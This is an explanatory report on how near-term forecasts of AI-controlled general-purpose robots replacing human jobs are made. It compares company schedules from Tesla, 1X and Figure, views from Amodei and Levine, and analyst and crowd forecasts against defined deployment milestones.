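# Robots Run by Multimodal AI Models and Human Jobs: How Near-Term Timelines Are Estimated

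## What exactly is being predicted

General-purpose robots can do many kinds of physical work, unlike the robots that have automated most of manufacturing, which are fixed machines that each repeat one task. Engineers have wanted general-purpose robots for decades. In the 2020s, companies began to connect robot bodies to large AI models like those behind chatbots, and the robots started to follow spoken instructions, handle some objects they had never encountered, and perform several actions in sequence. By late 2026, some heads of robot companies were saying that such robots would start taking over physical work within a year or two.

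Whether a forecast is right depends on which event it predicts. On 12 October 2026, Wang Xingxing, founder and head of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said the tipping point for large-scale commercial adoption was one to two years away, according to Feng's *Unitree's Wang Xingxing sees tipping point for embodied robots' mass commercial adoption*. He added that a full rollout would take longer. He defines the breakthrough as a robot completing 80% of the tasks people give it, without help, in 80% of places it has never seen, according to El Español's *Los robots humanoides ya se preparan para su 'momento ChatGPT'* (2026). David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, makes a much broader prediction in Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*, where he says robots will take over every physical task in two to five years.

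A robot could meet Wang's yardstick in 2027 and still fail one task in five, even in the places where it does well. Few warehouses would accept that failure rate. The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies worldwide to bring humanoids (robots with a roughly human body plan) into production-stage manufacturing and supply-chain work by 2028, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robots' 'ChatGPT moment' could come by 2027* (2026). Gartner's forecast could come true even if a robot meets Wang's yardstick, because the yardstick concerns what a robot is able to do and the forecast concerns what companies will rely on it for.

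### How an AI model comes to control a robot

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on a broad range of data and used for many purposes. A multimodal foundation model takes in several kinds of data, such as text, images and video. Given a photograph of a cluttered workbench, it can identify where the screwdriver is, but getting a robot arm to pick it up takes additional capabilities.

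One solution is to train the model further until it produces the movements itself, which makes it a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work. Many of these recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. The finished VLA takes in camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" and outputs robot movements. Google announced the first VLA, RT-2, in July 2023, and the newsletter Understanding AI compares its arrival to that of GPT-3 in language. Before RT-2, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), researchers usually trained a separate controller for each robot, task and environment, on far less data. VLAs are attractive because knowledge from the web might carry over to physical control.

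The alternative leaves the model unchanged and lets it use the robot as a tool, much as a chatbot might use a calculator or a web browser. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) calls this arrangement a *robot-use agent* and compares the model to a puppeteer. The model receives camera images, sends a command such as a new position for the gripper, then uses new images to choose the next command. It runs in a data centre and needs no tuning to a particular machine, so in principle any robot with an internet connection could become more capable on the day a better model comes out. This approach is slow because the model reasons between commands, and Isola grants that dedicated systems still perform far better. The term should not cover every robot that includes a chatbot. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) distinguishes an older arrangement, in which a language model writes the robot's program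 beforehand and cannot change its approach once the task is under way.

The two designs can work together. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at the AI company Anthropic in which general models supervised a VLA. The pair did far better than the general models alone. It did somewhat worse than the VLA alone, except on tasks the VLA could not manage by itself, where the strongest supervisors helped.

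An ordinary factory arm does none of this. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, following a path that a programmer fixed in advance. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis puts such "scripted motion" at level zero of its scale of robot autonomy, because it only works if the surroundings stay the same. If the car frame shifts by ten centimetres, an arm without sensors misses the joint. Within those limits, such arms work accurately and without rest, and car and electronics plants use many of them. The number of robots in use is therefore of little help in assessing the forecasts here. Amazon alone has more than a million robotic units in its warehouses, most of them with limited autonomy.

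### Five milestones

Forecasts are easier to compare when each refers to a definite event. Five events are enough, and the job of a warehouse worker who moves totes can illustrate all of them. Totes are the plastic bins used to move goods between shelves, conveyors and packing tables.

The first stage is a *demonstration*, in which a robot in its maker's own lab lifts a tote from a shelf and sets it on a conveyor while somebody films. The film proves that the movement is possible, but not how many takes it needed, whether the robot would have failed with another tote in another building, or who was in control. Staged videos usually rely on a person with a remote control or a pre-programmed routine, according to *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026). In one better demonstration, the American company Figure showed an uncut hour of a humanoid sorting packages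 at about a quarter of an average worker's speed, with a claimed accuracy of 95%.

In a *pilot*, the robot works in a real warehouse, with limits on the place, the task or the number of machines. It must handle overfilled totes, people who walk across its path, and a customer's time limits. The maker's engineers may be standing close by, and the customer may be paying mainly to learn something. A pilot can go on for a long time without leading to full rollout. Unitree began pilots in car factories and other sites in 2024, and two years later Wang still said that full rollout would take time.

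*Narrow deployment* begins when a customer pays to have the totes moved routinely and plans the day around it. This stage adds repetition. *Humanoid robots are coming*, a briefing from The Economist reprinted by Hindustan Times, notes that making a robot that can do a task once is much easier than making one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years. Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has reached this stage with the same task. By April 2026 it had moved more than 100,000 totes for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). A person moving one tote a minute would need about 210 eight-hour shifts, or roughly one working year, to move that many.

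The worker has other duties, though, such as clearing a jammed conveyor, gathering up what spilled, reporting a cracked tote and helping at the loading dock when a truck comes early. *Whole-job replacement* means that a robot does everything the employer hired the person for, with little human help. A robot can do one task well and still fall far short of this. Stretch, a box-unloading robot from Boston Dynamics, is on general sale and appears to unload faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot first. Remote human help counts too. Some companies already employ people in low-wage countries to watch over small fleets of delivery robots, so part of the job has moved abroad and the rest has disappeared.

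*Mass deployment* is whole-job replacement in enough warehouses and other workplaces to show up in national employment figures. It depends not only on what each robot can do but also on factories, parts, repairs, prices and customers' willingness to use the robots. The market research firm IDC, cited by Global Times, counted a little over 18,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, with more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. If shipments were divided the same way, about 2,700 of those robots went to all other uses.

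The last two steps need not happen in that order. If robots carried all the totes in a large warehouse and did nothing else, no robot there would have replaced a whole job, but the manager could divide the remaining duties among fewer people. Using robots for a narrow task on a very large scale could therefore reduce employment before any single robot could do a worker's whole job.

### Epoch AI's scale

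Rivière and Denain sorted tasks into five categories in February 2026. Their scale divides the low end more finely than the milestones do, and its highest category falls below the highest milestone.

| Category | What it requires | A task they placed there | Nearest milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Fragments of the task; core abilities unproven even in controlled settings | Assembling IKEA furniture | Short of a full demonstration |
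| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC case | Partial demonstration |
| Validated in lab | Most of the necessary abilities, with reasonable reliability, in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Demonstration |
| Pilot deployment | Real-world use within a limited area or scope | Delivering food | Pilot |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value and adequate safety and quality | Picking and placing varied warehouse items | Narrow deployment |

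The three lowest categories are useful because "a robot has done it on video" could describe a task in any of them. The scale has no category for whole-job replacement or mass deployment because it rates tasks, and a job usually contains several. For example, in February 2026, a worker who picked items and sorted packages had one task in production and one in the lab.

A place in the top category is also weaker evidence for the one-to-two-year claim than it may seem. Rivière and Denain rate whichever robot does a task best, whatever its shape and software. For warehouse picking, that includes Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm in a zone without people. They observe that the tasks robots already do commercially are the simpler ones, where purpose-built systems work well. Success at these tasks shows that a machine can do them, but not that a multimodal foundation model can, or that the same robot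 could learn a related task.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

Many of the dates in the news are *company schedules*, which say when a firm plans to ship a product or expects to reach some level of skill. Company heads know their machines better than outsiders do, but they also have shares to sell and engineers to recruit. Wang was nonetheless cautious in August 2026, when Unitree's stock had risen 460%. *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he expected the breakthrough in two or three years at the earliest and five to ten at the latest. In October he shortened this to one or two years, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *宇树王兴兴：具身智能最快明年迎ChatGPT时刻* (2026). Financial disclosures are a useful check on such statements. Agility listed its shares in November, and Black expects its quarterly reports to show the demand for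 its robots and how they compare with human workers.

*Expert judgement* draws on the experience of people in the field, individually or through surveys. Experts can be wrong in either direction. One roboticist devised a set of tests that he thought robots could not pass with only simple grippers and camera vision. Robots passed them within months, and he told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had "wildly underestimated" what such basic equipment could do. Passing a test does not show that a robot is reliable, however, and Rivière and Denain put average reliability on tasks from this challenge at around 52% for the company Physical Intelligence. Published expert ranges also tend to be wide, and they often concern a related event rather than the effect on jobs. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), a Spanish version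 of an Economist editorial, reports that experts expect the first million humanoids in American homes in 5 to 15 years, a forecast about household use more than employment.

*Crowd forecasts* come from sites such as Metaculus, which pose questions with written rules and combine the probabilities that many people give. Combining them partly cancels out individual errors, but not errors that everyone shares. The rules also matter, because a single filmed performance may be enough to settle a question about robots "doing a job".

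*Trend extrapolation* fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested general language models controlling real robot arms on six tasks and found that the record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. The best models averaged 45% to 48%, mostly for partial progress on tasks they seldom finished. If scores kept doubling at that rate, they would reach the 100% maximum in about two months, and the curve could not be extended further. The scores also do not measure how long a robot can hold a paying job.

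Forecasters who use *reference classes* ask how long similar things took in the past, and the answer depends heavily on which things they count as similar. Understanding AI describes the five years of progress from GPT-3 in 2020 to capable software agents in 2025. Five years from RT-2, which came out in 2023, would be 2028. Driverless cars took longer. Google started its project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in 2020, and the same eleven years from RT-2 would end in 2034.

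Finally, *calculations from factory and parts supply* estimate how many robots the world could build by a given year. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) combine the time it takes to build factories, the supply of components and the growth of comparable industries. They assume that robots have become able to do most manual tasks, so their result is a limit on how many could be built if that happens. It does not forecast whether or when robots will gain that ability, which is the hardest part to predict.

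People who use these methods fall into roughly three camps. The first, which includes Wang and Alex Gajewski of the Californian lab Pantograph, expects the decisive change within a year or two. Gajewski expects a robot to assemble other robots of its kind in less than two years. The second camp expects the change around 2030 or in the years after, and Reger's estimate of two to five years extends into that range. Robert Playter, head of Boston Dynamics when he spoke in January 2026, expected robots in factories between 2028 and 2030 and in homes about five years later, according to Antena 3's *Roboți cu abilități similare oamenilor vor apărea anul acesta, spune CEO-ul Nvidia*. The third camp expects the change to take decades. Its best-known member is the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* and co-founded the company behind the Roomba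 vacuum cleaner.

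## The case for one to two years

### What Tesla, 1X and Figure have promised

Tesla has the most detailed public schedule in the one-to-two-year camp. On 21 October 2026 it reported that it had started building Optimus, its humanoid robot, on high-volume lines in Fremont, California. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told analysts that the factory would need at least a year, perhaps a little more, to reach 20,000 robots a week. He expected the first deliveries to outside companies around the end of 2027, according to Tesla Mag, a French site that follows the company. Some news reports, including ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), gave 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 as a target, although "at least a year" sets only the earliest date. On 3 December Musk told shareholders to expect a useful robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter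 of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*.

The first outside customers would be companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock work, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. This is narrow deployment in the terms used above. Musk expects production to start with "a shallow slope" and his engineers to need until the end of 2027 to finish work on the robot's AI, reliability and service life. The hands are the hardest part. Tesla wants to keep 10,000 to 20,000 of the early robots in an "Optimus Academy", where they would practise tasks to produce the training data it lacks. Tesla has not published a price or the number of robots it has built.

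Musk has a large financial stake in this schedule. Tesla expected to invest more than $25 billion in 2026, about three times its 2025 investment, in Optimus, driverless taxis and other projects that earn little so far, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Investors value the company at $1.62 trillion, or 193 times its expected yearly profit, and *Tesla Aktie nach der Hauptversammlung* attributes that price to hopes for robots, driverless taxis and a merger with SpaceX. Musk's rough guess is that Optimus could one day bring in 80% of Tesla's revenue.

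When the home-robot company 1X opened a factory in Hayward, California, at the end of April 2026, its founder, Bernt Børnich, said humanoids would reach a critical mass in society in as little as two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California*. That would be the spring of 2028. He did not define "critical mass", so the claim would be hard to check. 1X (2026) announced a capacity of 10,000 NEO robots a year, rising to more than 100,000 by the end of 2027, with the first shipments to customers in 2026.

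The NEO robots those customers receive will do only basic chores on their own, and 1X has blocked cooking for now. For unfamiliar tasks, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee in the United States steers the robot through a virtual-reality headset, according to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. The sessions also supply training data. 1X could therefore meet its delivery targets with robots that still rely on people for much of their work. Børnich has a stake in these targets, as the founder of a company that depends on investment and advance orders.

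Brett Adcock, head of Figure, is the most ambitious of the three about what a robot will be able to do. In a podcast published on 16 November 2026, he said he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, but that he could not promise it. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) puts the target at roughly May 2027. Adcock would start selling to households only after Figure had shown the robot was safe and reliable, and he gave no date for that. According to OODA Loop's *Science fiction could become reality in 2026*, he had earlier predicted that a robot would work unsupervised for several days in unfamiliar homes in 2026, so the new target is later and easier.

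Figure's investors last valued it at $39 billion. Adcock put his own money in at the start, though reports of the amount differ. Sourcery's *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure* puts it at $100 million, and CzechCrunch's *Rozjel už čtyři miliardové firmy* at about $20 million. Figure is also already building robots. Koetsier's *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026) reports that by November the company had built its 1,000th Figure 03, the current model, at a cost 90% below that of the previous one, and held more than $2 billion in cash.

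If all three companies kept to their dates, at the end of 2027 some firms would have their first Optimus robots for dull or dangerous tasks, tens of thousands of households might own a NEO that sometimes needs a remote operator, and Figure would have a robot that can do housework for an afternoon. None of this would replace whole jobs. People who expect robots to take over jobs that soon generally rely on a further argument, which is more about AI than about robots.

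### Capable AI first, capable robots soon after

Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, made a short version of this case in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*. He said he had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in intellect, would exist within one to three years. He put the chance of such systems within ten years at 90%. He argued that they would design better robots than people can and would also be better at controlling them. For robotics, he said, "maybe tack on another year or two".

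Amodei does not think this depends on a particular breakthrough, because any of several advances would be enough. Developers might train a model on video games, simulated robots and computer screens until its control skills carried over to real machines. They might find a way for models to keep learning after training, so that a model could practise with an unfamiliar robot. Or a model might work out how to use the robot within a single session, from the images and results it receives.

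Adding Amodei's two ranges together gives early 2028 to early 2031, so only the optimistic end belongs in this section. He leaves unclear whether the extra year or two is for robots to become capable or for the robotics industry to grow large. He expects that growth to be very fast but "not infinitely fast". His company, Anthropic, sells the models in question and gains when investors expect rapid progress. But he also has a reason to get the date right, because Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two ahead, and he said that being a year too optimistic could bankrupt the company.

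### Ability by software update

Isola, a researcher at MIT, argued in September 2026 that many robots already exist and that a general model could start using them. If a model learned to control robots well next year, the world might therefore not have to wait for somebody to build more.

Isola argues that a robot-use agent takes much less work to set up than the AI in today's robots. Most robots now carry their own model, which engineers have adapted to that type of machine. Giving a robot AI is therefore a substantial project, and researchers still disagree about which kind of model to use. With a robot-use agent, the robot's owner or maker only has to let an outside model read the sensors and send movement commands. This may take only a software update, and it requires no new sensors, motors or on-board chips. In a warehouse with arms from three manufacturers, engineers would connect each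 arm once instead of adapting a model to each, and all the arms would improve whenever the outside model did. Isola thinks a car might become as easy for a model to control as a factory arm.

Isola's claim is about how widely ability spreads, not how well any one robot performs, and he gives no date for any effect on jobs. He changed his mind because older objections seem to be weakening. Researchers had argued that language models respond too slowly for the physical world, are poor at spatial reasoning (he cites the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li) and don't understand physical cause and effect well (he cites Yann LeCun). He thinks recent models have begun to overcome these limits, and he calls the latest demonstrations "tantalizing evidence".

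He has other concerns besides the slow reasoning and weaker performance noted earlier. The internet connection adds to the delay between commands. The setup may be less reliable than established robot software, which matters most where a mistake could hurt someone. A robot that takes commands over the internet could also be hacked. He suspects developers can overcome the delays and the unreliability.

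The number of existing robots that a model could run is hard to estimate. Five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics, cited in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Many resemble the welding arm described earlier, and a model in a data centre can do little with an arm that has no camera. Most are also already in use. An update could make a car plant's welding arms more flexible, but it would not make them available for other work, such as cleaning hotel rooms. Isola's argument is strongest for robots that have cameras, can move around and are idle part of the time, but there are far fewer of these.

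Running robots on cloud models also differs from the approach the three companies are taking. 1X puts a powerful chip in NEO's head so that the robot can see, reason and decide without relying heavily on the cloud, and Tesla plans a new chip of its own for Optimus in 2027. Either approach might still succeed if the other fails, so having both makes it more likely that one of them works by a given date.

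### The argument premise by premise

The short-timeline case has six premises. All of them must hold for mass deployment, but narrow deployment requires only some of them, in a weak form.

| Premise | For narrow deployment | For mass deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Models bring general knowledge | Not needed: training on one task is enough | Needed: jobs contain too many tasks to train for each |
| Models improve within months | Not needed where robots already do the task | Needed: robots still fail too often |
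| Usable bodies exist | Needed for one task | Needed for many tasks, with hands that last |
| Software spreads fast | Not needed: engineers can set up each site | Needed: there are too many sites for that |
| Buyers will pay | A few customers are enough | Needed across whole industries |
| Factories are being built | Small-scale production is enough | Needed for millions of robots |

**General knowledge.** In September 2026 Figure tested its robots in 30 rented homes that they had never been in. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, after training on the same kinds of task elsewhere, and completed 56% of 420 trials. A version that had the same task training but had not first learned from Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of human behaviour, completed 9%, according to Market Business News. The broad data evidently helped a great deal, but Figure ran the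 test itself and included only three kinds of chore, and the better version still failed 44% of the time. The recordings also showed people doing physical tasks, so the result is weaker evidence for Isola's idea that a general language model already knows enough.

The 54-day doubling time found by Leet and colleagues suggests that general language models are improving quickly at robot control. Amodei points to a related skill, operating a computer by looking at its screen. On OSWorld, a set of such tasks, Anthropic's models went from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. Robot bodies have improved more slowly. Figure's first robot ran for about an hour before a fault and its second for about a day, while faults in the Figure 03 fleet come weekly, according to Sourcery. These large gains took three generations of hardware and roughly four years. For mass deployment by 2028, the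 models would have to keep improving quickly until failures are rare, and the OSWorld results do not show how long the last few per cent will take.

**Usable bodies.** The best argument for this premise, which Patel put to Amodei, is that people can learn to steer today's robots from a distance, so the missing part must be intelligence. Some evidence supports this. CzechCrunch reported that in May 2026 Figure's robots sorted 12,732 parcels in ten hours against a person's 12,924, then continued for another 90 hours after the person stopped. That is close to human speed, and far better than the hour of work at a quarter of human speed mentioned earlier. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, an older Figure model placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding over about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, though BMW had to add safety barriers.

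However, both are single tasks, so they show only that the robots' bodies are good enough for narrow deployment. Patel's own test gives less favourable results in the home. In an early trial for journalists, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person was steering it the whole time, so poor AI cannot explain the result. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that 1X has since given NEO hands that can sense touch and control their force. Tesla also calls hands its hardest problem, so bodies for general work look unfinished.

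Anthropic's sales are about the most favourable example of how fast AI software can spread. Its revenue grew roughly tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025. Even so, Amodei said that large companies adopted its programming tool, Claude Code, many months later than small ones, because lawyers and security staff had to approve it and managers had to explain it to thousands of employees. Claude Code takes minutes to install and poses no risk of physical injury. A factory that lets a cloud model move heavy machinery near its workers will probably want more checks, and some of them will have to happen at each site.

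**Willing buyers.** 1X says it sold its entire first-year capacity of more than 10,000 NEO robots within five days. NEO costs $20,000, but the company's order page asks for only a refundable $200 deposit. If all the early customers paid that much, they have put down about $2 million towards $200 million worth of robots, which shows strong interest but very little commitment. The investment firm EQT plans to place 10,000 of the robots with companies it has invested in, but its venture arm led a funding round for 1X, so it is not an ordinary customer. The evidence supports a first wave of sales. Repeat orders will depend on how much work the robots do without help.

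**Factories.** The short-timeline camp can point to buildings and equipment. Tesla designed its Fremont line for a million robots a year and is building a larger factory in Texas. Adcock says that Figure's plant could make about 40,000 a year at full rate. But a factory that reaches a given *rate* at the end of 2027 will not yet have built a year's worth of robots. If Tesla's output rose in a straight line from zero to 20,000 a week over twelve months, it would make about 520,000 robots in that time. Musk expects a slower start. According to AllMind's *Company*, he said on an earlier call that the first part of the curve would be "quite flat and long" because Optimus has no existing supply chain, whereas electric cars could share wheels, mirrors and glass with other cars. On Tesla's own schedule, most of the robots that could affect national employment would leave the factory in 2028 or later,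 soon after the first outside customers began to try them.

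## The case for around 2030 and the years after

People in the middle camp generally accept that AI models are getting better at controlling robots and that some companies will pay for the results. They disagree with the one-to-two-year camp about how soon a robot that does one task can do many. They expect robots to do narrow work, mainly in warehouses and factories, for the rest of the 2020s and to gain broad ability around 2030 or in the early 2030s. Sergey Levine, a UC Berkeley robotics researcher who co-founded Physical Intelligence, a company that builds foundation models for robots, has explained in some detail how narrow work could lead to broad ability.

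### Levine's forecast

Levine gave his estimate in a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. He was estimating when a household robot could be told once to have dinner ready at six, do the laundry on Saturdays and discuss the shopping with its owner every Monday, and then keep doing so for six months or a year. Levine first said this would probably take fewer than ten years. When Patel asked whether his median was above five, he replied, "I think five is a good median," which puts his median estimate at 2030.

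He was more interested in another date, the start of what he calls the flywheel. Robots in use gather experience, the experience makes them better, and better robots get more work. He hoped this would start within one or two years, which would mean between September 2026 and September 2027.

To get started, a robot needs to do only one useful task well enough to be deployed, and it can leave the lab sooner if that task is narrow. Digit's contract to move totes would count as a start if the data from it also helped train a model for other work.

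Next, the work has to produce useful data. Levine thinks physical tasks are good for this because mistakes are easy to notice and often easy to undo. A robot that botches a T-shirt can unfold it and try again, which gets the shirt folded and produces an example of how to recover. A chatbot may get no signal that its answer was wrong. People working beside the robot also want it to succeed, so they help. While developing the model π0.5, Levine's team first steered the robots by teleoperation. Once the model was good enough, they found they could also improve it by standing next to the robot and giving instructions that a café worker could give, such as to put the cup in the sink.

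As a robot improves, its owner trusts it with more. Levine compares this to AI coding tools, which began by completing single functions and went on to write most of a routine code change. A robot that makes coffee might similarly end up running the coffee shop. That would require robots to combine old skills in new ways, and Levine has seen small signs that they do. For example, a laundry robot surprised the team when it accidentally picked up two shirts and threw one back in the bin. Other evidence addresses how far this ability extends.

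Falling prices would speed all this up, because cheaper robots lead to more robots in use, which produce more data. Levine used a $400,000 research robot in 2014, later bought arms for $30,000, and by 2025 was using arms that cost about $3,000. Better AI lowers the cost further, because a robot that can see and correct its errors doesn't need very precise motors.

Patel objected that driverless cars had once looked just as close. Levine answered that 2025 was a better year to start than 2009, when Google began its project, because computer vision had improved enormously and models could now make some common-sense inferences, such as what might happen to somebody who walks past a "slippery floor" sign. He added that a broken dish is an acceptable mistake for a dishwashing robot, while a car has to avoid nearly all serious mistakes from the beginning. He conceded that handling objects is in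 some ways much harder than driving.

A stronger objection from Patel was that chatbots already had huge numbers of users, yet had not obviously learned every job by doing it. Levine replied that AI companies do study how people use their models and adjust the models accordingly, and that a more automatic version of this process was close. But robots would have to learn from far fewer users than chatbots have.

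The robot data at Levine's company was one to two orders of magnitude smaller than the datasets used to train multimodal models, and he could not say how much would be enough. The company's model at the time worked from about one second of past images, whereas a housekeeper needs to remember what happened hours ago. Longer memory, a larger model and faster reactions all compete for the same computing power. Levine expected that storing the past more compactly and moving some of the reasoning to data centres would help. He did not think the remaining problems called for profoundly new ideas, but he said the single-digit estimate assumed a bit of luck.

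Levine's 2030 is a median date for a robot that could do a housekeeper's whole job, and he gave no date for when such robots would be common. Patel reasoned that a robot able to run a house could do most blue-collar work, so most of that work might be automatable in five years. Levine didn't endorse this and declined to estimate what percentage of physical labour could be automated. He expected people and robots working together to do better than either alone.

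Levine has a commercial interest in this view, but his company, Physical Intelligence, has since had results that fit it. According to Scientific American, its robots completed 11 of the 15 tests set by the roboticist Benjie Holson, much sooner than Holson expected. Their average reliability was 52%, so they would still have a lot to learn on the job.

### Would a customer keep the robot long enough?

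Robots get better by working, but they must already be fairly good to get work, so the cycle is hard to start. In *Humanoid robots*, the consultancy McKinsey lists four things that must improve before humanoids move from pilots to large-scale use: safety around people without fences, long running times without breakdowns, dexterity and mobility, and cost. McKinsey warns that makers that fix only some of these will remain stuck in "pilot purgatory".

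Slow robots can still be useful. Epoch AI estimates that robots are 3 to 10 times slower than people, and notes that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot three times slower than a person does a little under seven hours of human work, and one ten times slower does two. That may be enough for doing laundry at home while the owner is out, but a warehouse that wants to replace an eight-hour shift with one robot needs a machine no more than two and a half times slower than a person.

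Failures matter more, and their effect depends on how long they take to fix. If a robot fails one task in five and each failure takes a person as long to fix as doing the task by hand, the robot still saves 80% of the labour. If each fix takes five times as long, because somebody has to mop the floor and start again, the robot saves nothing. Figure's robots failed 44% of their trials in unfamiliar homes. At that rate, they would save no labour if fixing a failure took a little over twice as long as the chore. Folding towels is a sensible place to start because a badly folded towel does almost no harm.

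Companies can get around part of this problem at their own expense. 1X employees take over when NEO cannot manage, so a customer may keep a robot that isn't yet good enough on its own. Tesla plans to be its own first customer. Both arrangements can start the flywheel early, but 1X has to pay the operators, and Tesla would be running robots that earn little.

A bigger doubt is whether narrow work produces the right data. Digit would surely get better at moving totes by moving another million, but it might learn very little about clearing a jammed conveyor. Levine says that collecting more of the same kind of data can take a robot from 10 tasks to 100. Making it fast, robust and able to handle rare situations may take different data, and in 2025 his company was still trying to work out which. The flywheel could quite possibly turn for years and produce robots that are excellent at moving totes,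 but Levine's date also requires the range of tasks to grow.

### What analysts expect first

Gartner's forecast of fewer than 20 companies is consistent with narrow use of humanoids. Gartner (2026) also predicted that fewer than 100 companies would take humanoids beyond experiments through 2028, and that most humanoids in production would stay in tightly controlled settings. It considers current humanoids too clumsy and inflexible for jobs such as unloading trailers or picking mixed goods. Humanoids also cost several times as much as machines built for the task and get less done.

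Much of this is an objection to the human shape. Gartner prefers what it calls polyfunctional robots, such as a wheeled base with a telescopic arm that can move boxes, scan stock and carry out inspections. A multimodal foundation model could control these too, so Gartner could be right about humanoids while AI-controlled robots spread quickly in other forms. The number of companies is also a poor guide to the number of robots, since a single large retailer could use thousands.

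The consultancy Bain was more optimistic. In a brief for executives published no later than September 2025, it expected humanoids to take on "a meaningful share of physical jobs over the next three to five years", which means roughly 2028 to 2030. Bain did not say how large a share would be meaningful, and it told most companies that it was too soon to spend much money.

A later report, Bain (2025), is easier to check because it names specific tasks. It expects humanoids to pick totes, stack pallets and supply parts to production lines in closed industrial sites within three years, or by about 2028. By about 2030, they would prepare hotel rooms, haul laundry and carry hospital supplies. Open-ended work, such as helping older people or light construction, would start to emerge by 2035. Bain also expects battery swaps or fast charging to make eight-hour jobs possible by about 2030. At the time,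 most humanoids ran for only about two hours per charge, and Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports Bain's estimate that a full shift on one charge may be ten years away.

Even the first stage would be a large change. Counterpoint Research projects that logistics, car making and other manufacturing will account for 72% of humanoid installations by 2027, according to a Bank of America report cited by Fortune (2026). IDC put the share of deployments in such work at less than 15% in 2025. Rene Haas, head of the chip designer Arm, gave a longer timeline for the work itself, predicting in December 2025 that AI-controlled machines would automate "large sections" of factory work within five to ten years.

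Analysts expect robots in homes much later than Levine does. Fortune calls the household humanoid "a 2040s story", while Manufacturing Business Technology's *Humanoid Robot Market Could Reach Nearly $30 Billion by 2036* predicts that home robots will go on sale commercially after 2030 and sell in volume after 2035. Some of the gap arises because Levine estimates when robots will be able to do the work, while the analysts estimate when they will sell. They also disagree about how well household chores suit robots. Levine favors these chores because many mistakes there do little harm, but the analysts worry that every home is different, so a robot needs far more experience before it can be trusted in a new one.

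### What forecasting crowds expect

Metaculus has a series of robotics questions made with Epoch AI. On 5 December 2026, 16 forecasters put the date when general-purpose robots would be able to "build a small house on their own" at August 2032. On another question, about whether there would be "a large diffusion of robotics in the US household market before 2033", 18 forecasters expected 3.77 criteria to be met, a count that can't be read as a probability.

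In June 2026, the Metaculus question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer on their own?* had an estimate of August 2030, based on 19 forecasters. Only four months earlier, Epoch AI had placed one part of that job, connecting cables inside the case, in the second-lowest category of its scale. The August 2030 estimate fits the middle view well, but with so few forecasters, a few newcomers could move it.

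Two larger crowds have forecast whether useful general robots will exist before 2030. On Manifold, traders bet with the site's own currency, and the price serves as the probability. The market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* requires a robot that can do at least five complete chores from a list that includes laundry, dishes and cooking. The robot may take up to five times as long as a person and may need human help on at most 5% of attempts. Independent reviews must document its work in real homes. On Metaculus, forecasters have estimated the chance that a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video will be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030.

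| Date | Site and question | Chance | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Manifold, household robot | 67% | 560 |
| July 2025 | Manifold, household robot | 52% | 599 |
| October 2025 | Metaculus, robot under $20,000 | 42% | 70 |
| November 2025 | Manifold, household robot | 53% | 636 |
| December 2025 | Manifold, household robot | 49% | 640 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, robot under $20,000 | 74% | 112 |

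One probability fell by 18 points and the other rose by 32. The fall happened during 2025 and most of the rise could have come in 2026, so both crowds may have followed the same swing in opinion. The questions also measure different kinds of progress. A cheap robot that learns simple tasks from video but often fails at them might meet the Metaculus criteria. Its price would have to be under $20,000, which rules out NEO at exactly $20,000. The Manifold question requires reliability but sets no price limit, and the robot need not be on general sale.

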